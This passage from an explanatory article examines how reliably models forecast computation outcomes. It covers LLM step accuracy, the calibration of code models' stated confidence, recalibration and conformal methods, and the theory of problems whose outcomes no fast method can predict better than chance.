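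Kurtulush also checked whether theory could have predicted these results. One known limit on what a transformer can do in a single pass relies on no unproved assumptions, but for the models in the study it applies only to prompts longer than 10^(10^34) tokens. Proven limits therefore don't restrict what these models can do with prompts of realistic length, and the evidence about such prompts is experimental.

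Models can fail at computations of only two steps. *Physics of Language Models* (November 2026) tested how well newly trained models could state a person's year of birth. When the question took one step, every model was right at least 99% of the time. When the model first had to identify another person without writing the name down, most models were close to random guessing. Only the largest transformers, which had 8 billion parameters and had trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% accuracy. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

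### A hash in 196 steps

The 196-step figure at the start of this section comes from *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026), in which a language model worked through MD5. MD5 is a hash function that turns a text into a short string of digits called a digest. There is no known way to guess the digest of a new text, so a correct digest is strong evidence that the whole computation was correct.

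MD5 keeps four 32-bit numbers, a, b, c and d, and scrambles them in 64 rounds. The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had tools that did all the arithmetic. They prepared the text, supplied the constants for each round, mixed the numbers and converted the result into a digest. The model had to call the tools in the right order and copy the current numbers, each up to ten digits long, into the next call. After each round it also had to make the new number b, the old b c, the old c d and the old d a. The whole computation takes 196 calls (two to begin, three per round and two to finish), most of which depend on earlier results.

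On one provider's servers, 34 runs ended with a digest, and 21 of the digests (62%) were correct. For a step accuracy of 99%, p^n gives only 14%. Another 71 sessions on the same provider ended without a digest because the model got stuck in a loop or stopped early, or the researchers broke off a development run. Counting these as failures lowers the success rate to 20%. The true rate for a fair attempt lies between 20% and 62%, which corresponds to a p between 99.2% and 99.75%. On a second provider, the same model produced two digests, both wrong, and 71 sessions produced none.

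Much of the difference came from how the servers handled the model's reasoning. The model could carry the numbers through all 196 calls when the servers kept its earlier reasoning in the reasoning channel of the context, but it usually failed within the first 24 when they removed it. Pasting the removed reasoning into the visible part of the conversation didn't help. A step accuracy measured on one setup may therefore be useless for another, even if the weights and prompt are identical.

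The errors were also not independent. Independent errors would be scattered over all 64 rounds, but in seven of the long runs the model skipped rounds 40 to 47, and none of those runs succeeded. A few runs skipped rounds 24 to 31. Each gap is the second half of a 16-round block, as if the model had treated half a block as a whole one.

In a harder version, a second copy of the model replaced the tools and did the arithmetic. Pai and Xian sampled each calculation three times and took the majority answer, which removed most of the arithmetic errors. Voting works well here because each calculation is short and its errors are mostly random. Voting did not fix the main model's copying errors, which caused most of the remaining failures.

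### Lowering confidence on longer runs

Where accuracy declines in a regular way, a forecaster can measure the decline on short computations, which are quick to check, and lower its confidence on long ones accordingly. This requires knowing the computation's length, which is often unknown until the computation finishes. The program that starts with n = 27 and counts its own steps, for example, outputs its length, so the forecaster would already need the answer to make the adjustment. A model that has written out a trace can at least count the steps in it and use that count to set its confidence in the result.

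The forecaster also needs a curve. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a constant error rate per token fits poorly, and proposed a formula with two parameters. They assume that small inaccuracies build up as a model works through a long text, and that it writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. The total error has q independent components, each following a bell curve whose spread grows in proportion to the length c of the task. If r measures the noise, the accuracy is the probability that

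Z₁² + … + Z_q² < q / (rc²)

where each Z is a standard normal variable. For q = 2 this simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this curve, with r = 0.0004, with a constant error rate chosen to give the same accuracy at length 50.

| Length | Constant error rate | Accumulating error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | Almost 100% |
| 25 | 80% | 98% |
| 50 | 63% | 63% |
| 100 | 40% | 22% |
| 200 | 16% | 6% |

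Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning turned on. They used about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, including reversing a list, multiplying long numbers and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The formula fitted well in nearly every case, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy rose and fell erratically with the number of digits. When they prompted the model to use a digit-by-digit method, the formula fitted its accuracy too, which suggests that the model had been switching between methods.

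These fits use data from the whole range of lengths, which is easier than predicting accuracy on long runs from accuracy on short ones. A variant of the formula in which errors accumulate more slowly fitted about as well, so it's unclear which curve to use for lengths beyond the data. The parameters also change with the model and the prompt. All eight tasks repeat one simple operation, and most real programs are less uniform.

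Because the curve starts flat, a forecaster that extrapolates from short computations can greatly overestimate accuracy on long ones. Suppose it sees 98% accuracy at length 25 and assumes a constant error rate. It will expect 93% at length 100, but if the accumulating-error curve in the table is right, the true figure is 22%. Its Brier score on those runs would be about 0.67, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 50%. A few dozen runs at length 50 would be enough to reveal the mistake, since accuracy there would be 96% with a constant error rate and 63% on the accumulating-error curve.

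## Do the probabilities stay reliable when the problems change?

A forecaster that is well calibrated on one collection of problems can be badly calibrated on another. Distribution shift is a difference between the problems a model was trained on and those it is used on later. It changes which formulas share a forecast, but not whether any particular formula is satisfiable. For example, 80% of the random formulas with a forecast of 80% might be satisfiable, but only half of the scheduling problems with the same forecast.

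Accuracy and calibration can change separately. Suppose a forecaster is right about 73% of random formulas and 55% of industrial ones. If its average confidence also falls from 73% to 55%, it may still be calibrated, and users can see that they should rely on it less. If its confidence stays at 73%, it is overconfident on the industrial ones. Most studies of distribution shift report only accuracy.

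### What can change

For satisfiability, the best-studied change is formula size. The random forest and the exchangeable network both kept their accuracy as formulas grew from 100 variables to 600, but neither study published a calibration score. Calibration is a bigger worry for NeuroSAT, because a failed search is weaker evidence of unsatisfiability on large formulas than on the small ones it was trained on.

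Switching to a different random generator can harm predictions more than changing the size of the problems. Gal and colleagues trained the same network on two kinds of artificial 3-SAT formulas and tested it on 200 formulas from the G4SATBench collection, all with 10 to 40 variables. They generated one kind with generic recipes and the other to match several statistics of the benchmark, such as how unevenly the variables occur. Accuracy stayed just above 50% however many generic formulas they used, but reached 64% with 10,000 matched formulas. They report no calibration results, so it is unclear whether the network trained on generic formulas gave probabilities near 50%, as its accuracy warranted, or more extreme ones.

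Industrial formulas differ even more from random ones. Gal and colleagues warn that matching the statistics of industrial problems cannot reproduce their hidden community structure, and they do not promise accuracy on these problems. There is also no direct evidence on calibration for this shift.

A new solver version can make every running-time forecast wrong, but it doesn't affect forecasts of satisfiability, because the answer doesn't depend on the solver. Tuero and Buro's network widens its forecasts when a formula's features are unusual, but a solver update doesn't change the features, so its forecasts stay as narrow as before. If the new version is twice as fast on every formula, subtracting 0.3 from each forecast in log10 seconds corrects the error. If it is ten times as fast on half of the formulas and no faster on the rest, no single correction works. There seem to be no published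 tests of calibration across solver versions.

Unfamiliar code often lowers accuracy. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe such losses as common in *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, a study of five models on seven tasks under five types of shift. For output prediction, altering CRUXEval inputs and swapping the meanings of operators each greatly reduced some models' accuracy. All these results concern accuracy rather than calibration, which can't be measured without a confidence from the model.

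### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A random forest or a graph network produces a probability as its output. With a language model, researchers have to choose where to get one:

- Token probabilities: the model gives a probability to each token it writes. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but long answers then always score low, so many studies use the geometric mean instead. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is 0.68 and the geometric mean is 0.88.
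- Agreement among samples: the model answers the same question many times, and the confidence is the share of samples that give the most common answer.
- A stated percentage: the prompt asks the model how likely its answer is to be right.
- A probe: a small classifier learns to predict from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right.

Most studies of code models use these methods to assess whether a program the model wrote is correct. Checking whether two samples agree is easier when the model predicts a program's output instead. A programming problem has many correct solutions, but a deterministic program with a fixed input has one output, so the check only requires comparing two values. Token probabilities can be misleading after a chain of thought, however, because the final answer mostly copies a result the model has already written. Its tokens can therefore have probabilities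 near 1 even when the result is wrong.

In *Open the Oyster*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked six models to predict the output of each of the 800 CRUXEval functions and to give their confidence as a percentage. The first three columns of numbers in the table follow algebraically from the published scores. The last column shows the Brier score after Platt scaling, a correction explained below.

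| Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy | Brier score of always stating the accuracy | Brier score as stated | Brier score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 98% | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90% | 66% | 0.223 | 0.257 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87% | 56% | 0.246 | 0.317 | 0.222 |
| Qwen3 14B | 92% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.420 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 79% | 32% | 0.218 | 0.418 | 0.199 |
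| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93% | 45% | 0.247 | 0.477 | 0.246 |

The stated confidence of DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, roughly matched its accuracy. The other five models were overconfident by 24 to 48 percentage points. The correction removed most of their overconfidence, but their Brier scores were still at most a tenth better than those of a constant forecast. Their percentages therefore contained little information about which answers were right.

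Wang and colleagues also report an "expected calibration error", but they compute it as the average distance between each confidence and its outcome, without bins. By that measure, a perfectly calibrated forecast of 50% has an error of 0.5. This explains why DeepSeek V3's error rose from 0.34 to 0.42 after the correction, even though its Brier score improved.

When a fresh copy of Qwen3 14B judged the answer without seeing the earlier conversation, the corrected Brier score was 0.200 instead of 0.246.

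The same study shows how calibration can fail when only the question changes. On REval, a benchmark built from 154 functions, DeepSeek R1's average confidence was about 95% when it predicted outputs and 93% when it predicted which statement would run next. Its accuracy, inferred from the published scores, was about 97% on outputs and 73% on next statements. A correction fitted to the output questions would have left the model about 20 points overconfident about the next statement.

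### Evidence from generated code

Raw token probabilities are usually unreliable for generated code. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had models write Python functions that are easy to write insecurely. The binned expected calibration error was about 0.8 when they took confidence in the code's security from token probabilities, and between 0.25 and 0.48, depending on the model, when they used percentages the models stated. Training on human preferences may be part of the reason. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), it can harm the calibration of token probabilities, and the percentages stated by models trained this way can be more reliable.

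Siddiq and colleagues then moved from single functions to security patches for existing projects in four programming languages. The error of the stated percentages rose from 0.41 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.16 to 0.72 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 0.24 to 0.73 for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Measured calibration got much worse, but several things changed at once, including the task. Part of the increase comes from counting patches that failed to build as insecure. They report almost no error for agreement among samples, but that result is circular because the "confidence" was the share of samples that passed the real tests.

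A fairer version of the agreement method runs the sampled programs and compares what they do. *Code-MUE* (2026), which does this, reports a rank correlation as strong as −0.98 between its uncertainty score and correctness, though even a perfect rank correlation is compatible with poor calibration. Lalwani, Rakasi and colleagues, in *When Uncertainty Isn’t Enough*, compared five other methods on three small models. The best one asked the model several times whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". However, *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) concludes that uncertainty derived from the model doesn't reliably identify programs that fail when run. Running the samples, as *Code-MUE* does, adds information from outside the model.

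In output prediction, agreement among a model's answers also does not guarantee that they are correct, because a model that treats a swapped "+" as addition every time will give consistent but wrong answers.

Probes have had moderate success. In *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) predicted whether programs written by Code Llama 7B were correct, with 69% accuracy. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) used probes on a small model to estimate which lines of a larger model's code would need changing. Their Brier score was about 20% better than that of a constant forecast. A probe trained only on code showed some ability to find errors in ordinary prose, but only after they rescaled its probabilities. It had kept some of its ability to rank answers but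 lost its calibration.

### Three ways to rescale a probability

Recalibration takes a finished forecaster and a set of problems with known answers, and learns a function that converts each stated probability into a better one. The usual starting point is the log-odds of the stated probability p:

ℓ = ln(p / (1 − p))

Temperature scaling divides ℓ by a single number T and converts the result back into a probability. If T is above 1, forecasts move towards 50%. A forecast of exactly 50% stays the same whatever T is, so the method can't correct a forecaster that gives each formula in a set a 50% chance of being satisfiable when 70% of them are.

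Platt scaling can shift all the forecasts up or down, because it replaces the model's score ℓ with aℓ + b, where b sets the shift. Logistic regression estimates a and b from problems with known answers, and a few hundred are often enough because there are only two numbers to estimate.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher forecast should never get a lower corrected probability. Suppose that 50% of the formulas with a forecast of 0.5 are satisfiable, but only 40% of those with a forecast of 0.6, and that the two groups are the same size. The method merges the groups and gives both a corrected probability of 45%. It can correct errors of almost any shape, but it has to estimate each group's probability from that group's data alone. With 20 formulas in a group, the standard error of the observed share of satisfiable formulas is about 11 percentage points.

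None of these methods helps much to decide which answers to trust. Temperature scaling, and Platt scaling with a positive a, keep the forecasts in the same order, so the 100 most confident answers are the same before and after. Isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses the order. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, tested all three on seven models that classify functions as vulnerable or defective. Calibration scores often improved, but decisions about which predictions to accept and which to pass to a person did not consistently improve.

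All three methods also assume that the relationship between stated probabilities and outcomes will stay the same. Wang and colleagues fitted and tested their corrections on different parts of the same benchmark. They warn that a shift could weaken the corrections or introduce new biases, but did not test this.

### Repairing the average and missing the groups

Suppose a forecaster learns from small random formulas and gives each one either an 80% or a 20% chance of being satisfiable. On those formulas it is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.16. A company then uses it on formulas from its own scheduling system and solves 200 of them to check the forecasts. Half of the 200 come from simple schedules and resemble random formulas. The other half involve many interchangeable workers, and the clues the forecaster relies on don't help predict whether these formulas are satisfiable.

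| Formulas | Forecast | Number solved | Satisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple schedules | 80% | 50 | 40 |
| Simple schedules | 20% | 50 | 10 |
| Interchangeable workers | 80% | 50 | 25 |
| Interchangeable workers | 20% | 50 | 25 |

Of the 100 formulas with a forecast of 80%, 65 are satisfiable, and of the 100 with a forecast of 20%, 35 are. The forecaster is overconfident by 15 percentage points, and its Brier score of 0.25 is no better than that of always forecasting 50%. Temperature scaling with T = 2.24 changes the 80% forecasts to 65% and the 20% forecasts to 35%, which reduces the expected calibration error on the 200 formulas to zero and the Brier score to 0.2275.

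But the corrected forecasts are wrong for both kinds of schedule. Of the formulas with a forecast of 65%, 80% of those for simple schedules are satisfiable, so the forecast is now too low for them, while only 50% of those for schedules with interchangeable workers are satisfiable. The forecasts for schedules with interchangeable workers have a Brier score of 0.2725, which is still worse than always forecasting 50%. Correcting each kind separately would lower the overall score to 0.205.

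Multicalibration requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025) tested it in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* on programs that Qwen3 Coder wrote in 40 languages. They used the average token probability as the starting confidence. Unadjusted, it had a Brier score 24% worse than a constant forecast. Platt scaling made the score 16% better than the constant forecast, and a method that also used each program's language, length and complexity made it 32% better.

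The average concealed a very large error on one language. For Rust, the typical gap between confidence and the share of correct programs was about 75 percentage points before any correction, 50 after Platt scaling and 19 with the group-aware method. (These are square roots of the average squared gaps that Campos and colleagues report.)

Group-aware methods need solved examples from every group. In the scheduling example, each row of the table has 50 formulas, so the observed shares have standard errors of six or seven percentage points. With 20 kinds of schedule instead of two, each row would have five formulas and the standard errors would be around 20 points. A kind of schedule that nobody labeled, or a programming language that appears only after the fitting, would get no correction of its own.

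*Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* examined over 24 million interactions with coding assistants and found that, even with that much data, a single Platt correction for all users did not consistently make the confidence more useful. The study measured whether developers accepted the suggestions, not whether the code was correct.

### Bounds from conformal prediction

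Conformal prediction produces a range or set of answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose a researcher has a running-time model and 199 solved formulas that were not used to fit it. For each formula, they divide the actual running time by the predicted one, then sort the 199 ratios. If the 180th smallest ratio is 3, the upper bound for a new formula is three times its predicted running time.

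If the new formula comes from the same distribution as the other 199, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined order, so it is no larger than the 180th with probability at least 180/200, or 90%. This argument assumes nothing about the solver or the quality of the model. A bad model only makes the bound higher. Runs that reach the time limit can count as infinite ratios, and the bound stays finite if there are at most 19 of them.

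For satisfiability, the method answers "satisfiable", "unsatisfiable" or both. A forecaster that is 80% accurate at the threshold would have to answer "both" for many formulas in order to be right 90% of the time.

The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift because the new ratio is not equally likely to fall at every rank among the earlier ones. Suppose the model's errors in log10 seconds follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.37, which makes the 90% bound about three times the prediction. On another family of formulas, the predictions are too low by 0.5 on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The bound then holds for only 48% of the new formulas, and the user gets no warning. Even without a shift, the 90% is an average over all formulas, so the bound could hold for 99% of one half and 81% of the other.

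*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (2026) uses a related method to build sets of programs that contain a correct one with high probability. The method runs test cases on a set of calibration problems, so its guarantee also depends on new problems resembling those. No one appears to have tested whether such guarantees hold when the problems change, either for solver running times or for predicted outputs.

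### Testing on problems small enough to solve

Anyone can check a forecaster's calibration on small problems by generating and solving them. Gal and colleagues measured how long this takes for random 3-SAT near the threshold. Using the solver CaDiCaL, they needed 9 milliseconds to produce a pair of formulas, one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable, with 100 variables, half a second with 200 and 4 seconds with 250. A thousand pairs of the 250-variable size would therefore take a little over an hour. They extrapolate that a single pair would take more than a day with 500 variables and some 300,000 years with 1,000.

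A forecaster can therefore measure its calibration at several sizes and extend the trend. Suppose the best temperature T is 1.0 for formulas with 100 variables, 1.2 with 150 and 1.4 with 200. A straight line through these values gives 1.6 for 250 variables, and an hour of solving is enough to check that value. If it is right, using 1.8 for 300 variables is reasonable, but using 3.0 for 600 would be risky.

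This procedure is most reliable when one random generator produces all the sizes, the forecaster's inputs mean the same thing at every size, and the solver finishes every test problem. The forest trained on 100-variable formulas, with its features rescaled for each size, came close to meeting these conditions.

Small cases are misleading when something changes between the sizes one can test and the sizes one cares about. A network may nearly solve small formulas but not large ones, and a language model's accuracy may drop steeply beyond a certain length, as in the accumulating-error curve of the previous section. Programs can also change their behaviour with size. Some sorting routines use one method for short lists and another for long ones, so tests on short lists can't show how well a model predicts the behaviour of the other method. Industrial problems often have no small versions to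 test. A small circuit, for example, has a different design from a large one.

The time limit causes a less visible problem, because it affects which formulas get an answer. Suppose a company has 1,000 formulas, half of them satisfiable, and its solver finishes 400 of the satisfiable ones and 200 of the others. Then 67% of the 600 solved formulas are satisfiable, compared with only 25% of the 400 unsolved ones. A forecaster that gave every formula a 67% chance would look perfectly calibrated on the solved formulas, the only ones with known answers. But its forecasts would be 42 percentage points too high on the unsolved formulas, which are the ones the company still needs forecasts for.

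The company could check for this error by imposing a shorter time limit. It would recalibrate on only the formulas that its solver finishes within a minute, then test the forecasts on those that take between a minute and an hour. If the forecasts are too high for the slower formulas, they are probably too high for the unsolved ones as well.

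## Are there results that no fast method can predict better than chance?

Such results probably exist, although nobody has proved it. Modern cryptography assumes that some results look random to anyone without the time to compute them. If that is right, no fast method can do better than assigning a probability of 50% to some yes-or-no questions, and a network's failure to beat chance on them isn't due to a flaw in the network.

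SHA-256 is a hash function like MD5 but with a longer digest, of 256 bits. It processes a one-gigabyte file as about 16 million blocks in order, mixing each one into a running state. Suppose a forecaster has a thousandth of the time this takes and must give a probability that the last bit of the digest is 1. The forecaster can process only a small part of the file, and changing a single character anywhere in the rest would change about half the bits of the digest. Splitting the file among many processors would not help, as far as anyone knows, because each step needs the result of the one before.

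If the function behaves as cryptographers assume, the forecaster should answer 50% for every file. When a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the forecaster can't predict it, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of 0.25 + (p − ½)². That is 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, 0.26 for 60% and 0.41 for 90%.

Unpredictability has to be a claim about many files, because for any single file, one of two trivial programs, "always answer 1" and "always answer 0", gives the right answer immediately. In *Average-Case Complexity*, Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) therefore define hardness over random inputs. A yes-or-no function is hard on average, for a given circuit size and error rate δ, if every circuit up to that size gets more than a share δ of the inputs wrong. For the hash bit, δ would be just under one half. Networks predict satisfiability at the threshold with over 80% accuracy, so it is much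 less hard in this sense.

NP-completeness doesn't guarantee that a problem is hard on average. Whether P ≠ NP would even imply that some problems in NP are hard on average is a major open question, according to Bogdanov and Trevisan.

The main evidence for cryptographic assumptions is that many people have tried and failed to break them, but new attacks sometimes succeed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports AI-discovered attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. The estimated security of one version of HAWK fell from 128 bits to at most 108, according to *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026). Breaking that version would take about a millionth of the intended number of steps, which is still too many to be practical. The AES attack covers 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds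 and does not threaten the full version.

### Hard-core bits

A one-way function is quick to compute but infeasible to reverse for typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate. Bogdanov and Trevisan explain that no cryptography is possible without one-way functions.

A one-way function can still reveal a lot about its input, for example by copying half of it unchanged and scrambling only the rest. A hard-core bit is a yes-or-no property of the input that no fast algorithm can predict from the output noticeably better than chance.

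Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved that one can construct such a bit from any one-way function f. In their construction, someone chooses a secret input x and a random set of positions in it, then publishes f(x) and the positions. The hard-core bit is 1 if x has an odd number of 1s in those positions. If x is 10110 and the positions are the first, third and fifth, the selected bits are 1, 1 and 0, so the hard-core bit is 0. When f never gives two inputs the same output, f(x) and the positions fully determine this bit, so a forecaster with enough time could work it out.

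The proof turns a good predictor into a way of reversing f. Suppose a program predicts the bit correctly for 90% of the possible sets of positions. To find the first bit of x, we run the program on a random set, then on the same set with the first position added (or removed, if it was already there). The true answers differ exactly when the first bit of x is 1. Both predictions are right at least 80% of the time, so a majority vote over many random sets gives the bit. Doing this for every position recovers x, which should be infeasible. Goldreich and Levin found a more elaborate argument that works for any noticeable advantage over 50%.

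### How XOR removes a small advantage

Many problems are only mildly unpredictable. Yao's XOR lemma, from 1982, shows how to make them almost completely unpredictable by taking the XOR of several one-bit answers, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

Suppose a forecaster predicts each of k bits correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent. Its prediction of the XOR is right whenever it makes an even number of errors, which has probability

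½ + ½(2p − 1)^k

| Accuracy on one bit | 2 bits | 5 bits | 10 bits | 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 62.5% | 51.6% | 50.05% | 50.00005% |
| 84% | 73.1% | 57.3% | 51.1% | 50.02% |
| 99% | 98.0% | 95.2% | 90.9% | 83.4% |

The best network for threshold formulas with 600 variables predicted satisfiability correctly about 84% of the time. Given ten such formulas, it could correctly predict whether an odd number of them are satisfiable only 51% of the time.

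The calculation assumes that the forecaster predicts each bit separately. A better method might use all the inputs together to predict the XOR directly. *Strong XOR Lemma for Communication with Bounded Rounds* (2022) points out that the advantages may not multiply in this way when the bits are not independent.

Yao's lemma limits these cleverer methods too. In the version that *General Hardness Amplification of Predicates and Puzzles* (2010) proves, suppose that every circuit of a certain size predicts a single bit with probability below 1 − δ/2. Then circuits that are smaller by some factor predict the XOR of k such bits with probability at most

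½ + (1 − δ)^k + ε

If 75% is the limit for one bit, δ is 0.5, and the limit for ten bits is 50.1% plus ε. ε can be arbitrarily small, but the smaller it is, the smaller the circuits the result covers. The result also gives no bound for the satisfiability example, because nobody has shown that 84% is the best a fast method can do.

Bogdanov and Trevisan explain the lemma using a result by Russell Impagliazzo. If every small circuit is wrong on at least a fraction δ of the inputs, then some fixed set containing a fraction δ of all inputs is so hard that every somewhat smaller circuit does little better than guessing on it. The XOR of the answers for k random inputs is almost unpredictable unless all k inputs fall outside this set, which happens with probability (1 − δ)^k. If δ is 20% and k is 20, this probability is about 1.2%.

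The XOR of several answers to an NP problem may no longer be an NP problem. Ryan O'Donnell found other ways of combining answers that keep the combined problem in NP. His result implies that if any NP problem is even mildly hard on uniformly random inputs, some NP problem is hard to predict with accuracy much above 50%. *Nearly Optimal Average-Case Complexity of Counting Bicliques Under SETH* (2020) proves a version of the XOR lemma for certain problems that are feasible but slow to solve. These problems are closer to the hash bit.

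### Parity

When a trained network stays at 50% accuracy, the problem may be unpredictable, or the training may have missed an easy rule. Parity is the standard example of an easy rule that training misses. A string of bits is labelled 1 if it has an odd number of 1s in certain positions, and the learner has to work out from labelled examples which positions matter.

Simple algebra solves this. Let s₁ be 1 if the first position counts and 0 if it doesn't, and so on. Each example then gives an equation in which only odd and even matter:

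- 1000 has label 1, so s₁ = 1
- 1100 has label 1, so s₁ + s₂ is odd and s₂ = 0
- 0110 has label 1, so s₂ + s₃ is odd and s₃ = 1
- 0011 has label 0, so s₃ + s₄ is even and s₄ = 1

The first, third and fourth positions count. For strings of d bits, a number of random examples proportional to d is enough, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations quickly.

Gradient training, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce the average error, usually fails on the same examples once more than a few dozen positions affect the label, because knowing only part of the rule doesn't improve predictions. If three positions affect the label, the first bit matches it for exactly half of the possible strings, and so does any other rule that ignores one of the three. The average error therefore gives almost no signal about which way to adjust the weights.

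Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with random noise added at each step, needs exponentially many steps in the number of positions that count toward the parity to learn it, even though a small network can represent parity exactly. For example, suppose all the positions in a 2,000-bit string count, the hidden layer has 2,001 units, and the noise and starting weights have variance 1. Their theorem implies that after 50,000 steps, the average product of the network's output and the label (coded as 1 or −1) is almost certainly below 10^−48, compared with 1 for a perfect network.

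The classic theorems on parity show only that any given algorithm must fail on some rule. In 2022, Abbe and Boix-Adsera proved that certain fixed rules, such as those in which half of the positions count, are hard for some training methods. Their result doesn't cover the simplest rule, in which all the positions count, but Shoshani and Shamir's applies to every rule with enough positions, including that one.

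The difficulty comes from the combination of network and training method. Shoshani and Shamir note that gradient training can learn any parity with a network designed to carry out Gaussian elimination. Intermediate steps also help, because a model that writes down a running parity only has to combine two bits at a time. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that transformers can learn parity efficiently this way, and *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better learning guarantee with such steps than without them.

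Small changes can make parity hard for every known method. If only a few positions count and a small share of the labels are wrong, Gaussian elimination fails. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that researchers believe this problem is computationally hard. Some learning problems are as hard as breaking encryption. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (2020) describes how researchers encoded encrypted messages as training examples that a simple neural network could label correctly. Any algorithm that learned to predict those labels would break the encryption. Test accuracy would be about 50% in all of these cases, so it can't show whether a fast method exists.

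### The best forecast a fast algorithm can make

Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, define what it means for a forecast to be the best one available. They begin with a car whose licence plate number is 7614829 and ask how likely this number is to be prime. About one in 16 numbers of this size is prime. Someone who has time to check only that the number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 can multiply this by 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, which gives a little over one in five. (The number is in fact 271 × 28,099.)

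Their definition concerns a yes-or-no problem with a distribution of instances for each size k. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer for instance x is yes and 0 if it is no. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of k. A polynomial-time algorithm P is an optimal estimator if, for every other polynomial-time algorithm Q,

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k)

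where ε(k) becomes negligible as k grows. Both expectations are Brier scores, so no fast algorithm can score noticeably better than P on large instances. For a hard-core bit of a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output, Kosoy and Appel prove that always answering ½ is optimal.

This definition doesn't cover the hash bit or the licence plate, because polynomial-time algorithms can solve both exactly, so an optimal estimator would do the same. To cover the licence plate, Kosoy and Appel suggest replacing polynomial time with a stricter limit, such as what many processors can compute in a few sequential steps, but they don't develop this version.

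An optimal estimator makes errors, but no fast algorithm can predict their direction. If S is any bounded quantity that a fast algorithm can compute from the instance and the forecast, then

E[(P(x) − f(x)) × S(x, P(x))] ≈ 0

Suppose a forecaster gives every threshold formula a 50% chance of being satisfiable, but a simple rule predicts satisfiability correctly 65% of the time. Let S be 1 when the rule predicts "satisfiable" and −1 otherwise, and let the outcome be 1 for a satisfiable formula and 0 for an unsatisfiable one. The product of S and the forecast minus the outcome is −0.5 when the rule is right and 0.5 when it is wrong. Its average is −0.15, so the forecaster is not optimal. Adding 0.15 × S changes the forecasts to 65% and 35% and lowers the Brier score by 0.15² = 0.0225, from 0.25 to 0.2275.

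Kosoy and Appel show that the two properties are almost equivalent. If the correlation with every such S is negligible, P is optimal. Conversely, if P is optimal, the correlations are at most about √ε, provided the algorithms can use a small amount of the "advice" described below.

This implies that the forecasts are approximately calibrated, again with some advice. If a share α of the instances get forecasts between 70% and 80%, the share of yes answers among them is at most √(ε/α) outside that range. If ε is 0.0001, this is 5 percentage points when α is 4% and 20 points when α is 0.25%. A similar guarantee holds for any sufficiently large group of instances that a fast algorithm can pick out, so the property is closely related to multicalibration.

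### Advice strings and trained weights

Kosoy and Appel prove that an optimal estimator exists for every problem of this kind if the algorithms can use an advice string, which is extra information that depends on the size of the instances and the time allowed, but not on the particular instance. Finding the string may take any amount of time. Its length only needs to grow like the logarithm of the time allowed, which is about 20 bits for a million steps. In the proof, the string encodes the program of that length with the lowest Brier score.

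An optimal estimator may not exist without advice. If all instances of a problem of the same size have the same answer, but no fast algorithm can work it out, one bit of advice for each size would allow perfect forecasts. Kosoy and Appel prove that an estimator that is optimal among algorithms without advice must also do as well as algorithms with a fixed number of advice bits. An optimal estimator for this problem would therefore have to be almost perfect without advice, which is impossible.

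Advice is unnecessary if a fast program can generate random instances together with their answers. The estimator then generates some solved examples, tries every short program on them, and uses the one with the lowest average squared error. In Kosoy and Appel's construction, with a limit of about a million steps per run, the estimator tests about two million programs on 800 examples each. This is an idealised form of machine learning that uses exhaustive search instead of gradient training.

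Both existence results use a looser meaning of "negligible" than the result on hard-core bits. By that looser meaning, even a problem that takes somewhat more than polynomial time, such as k^(log k) steps, counts as perfectly predictable. According to MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of this work, practical optimal estimators without advice are known only in very special cases.

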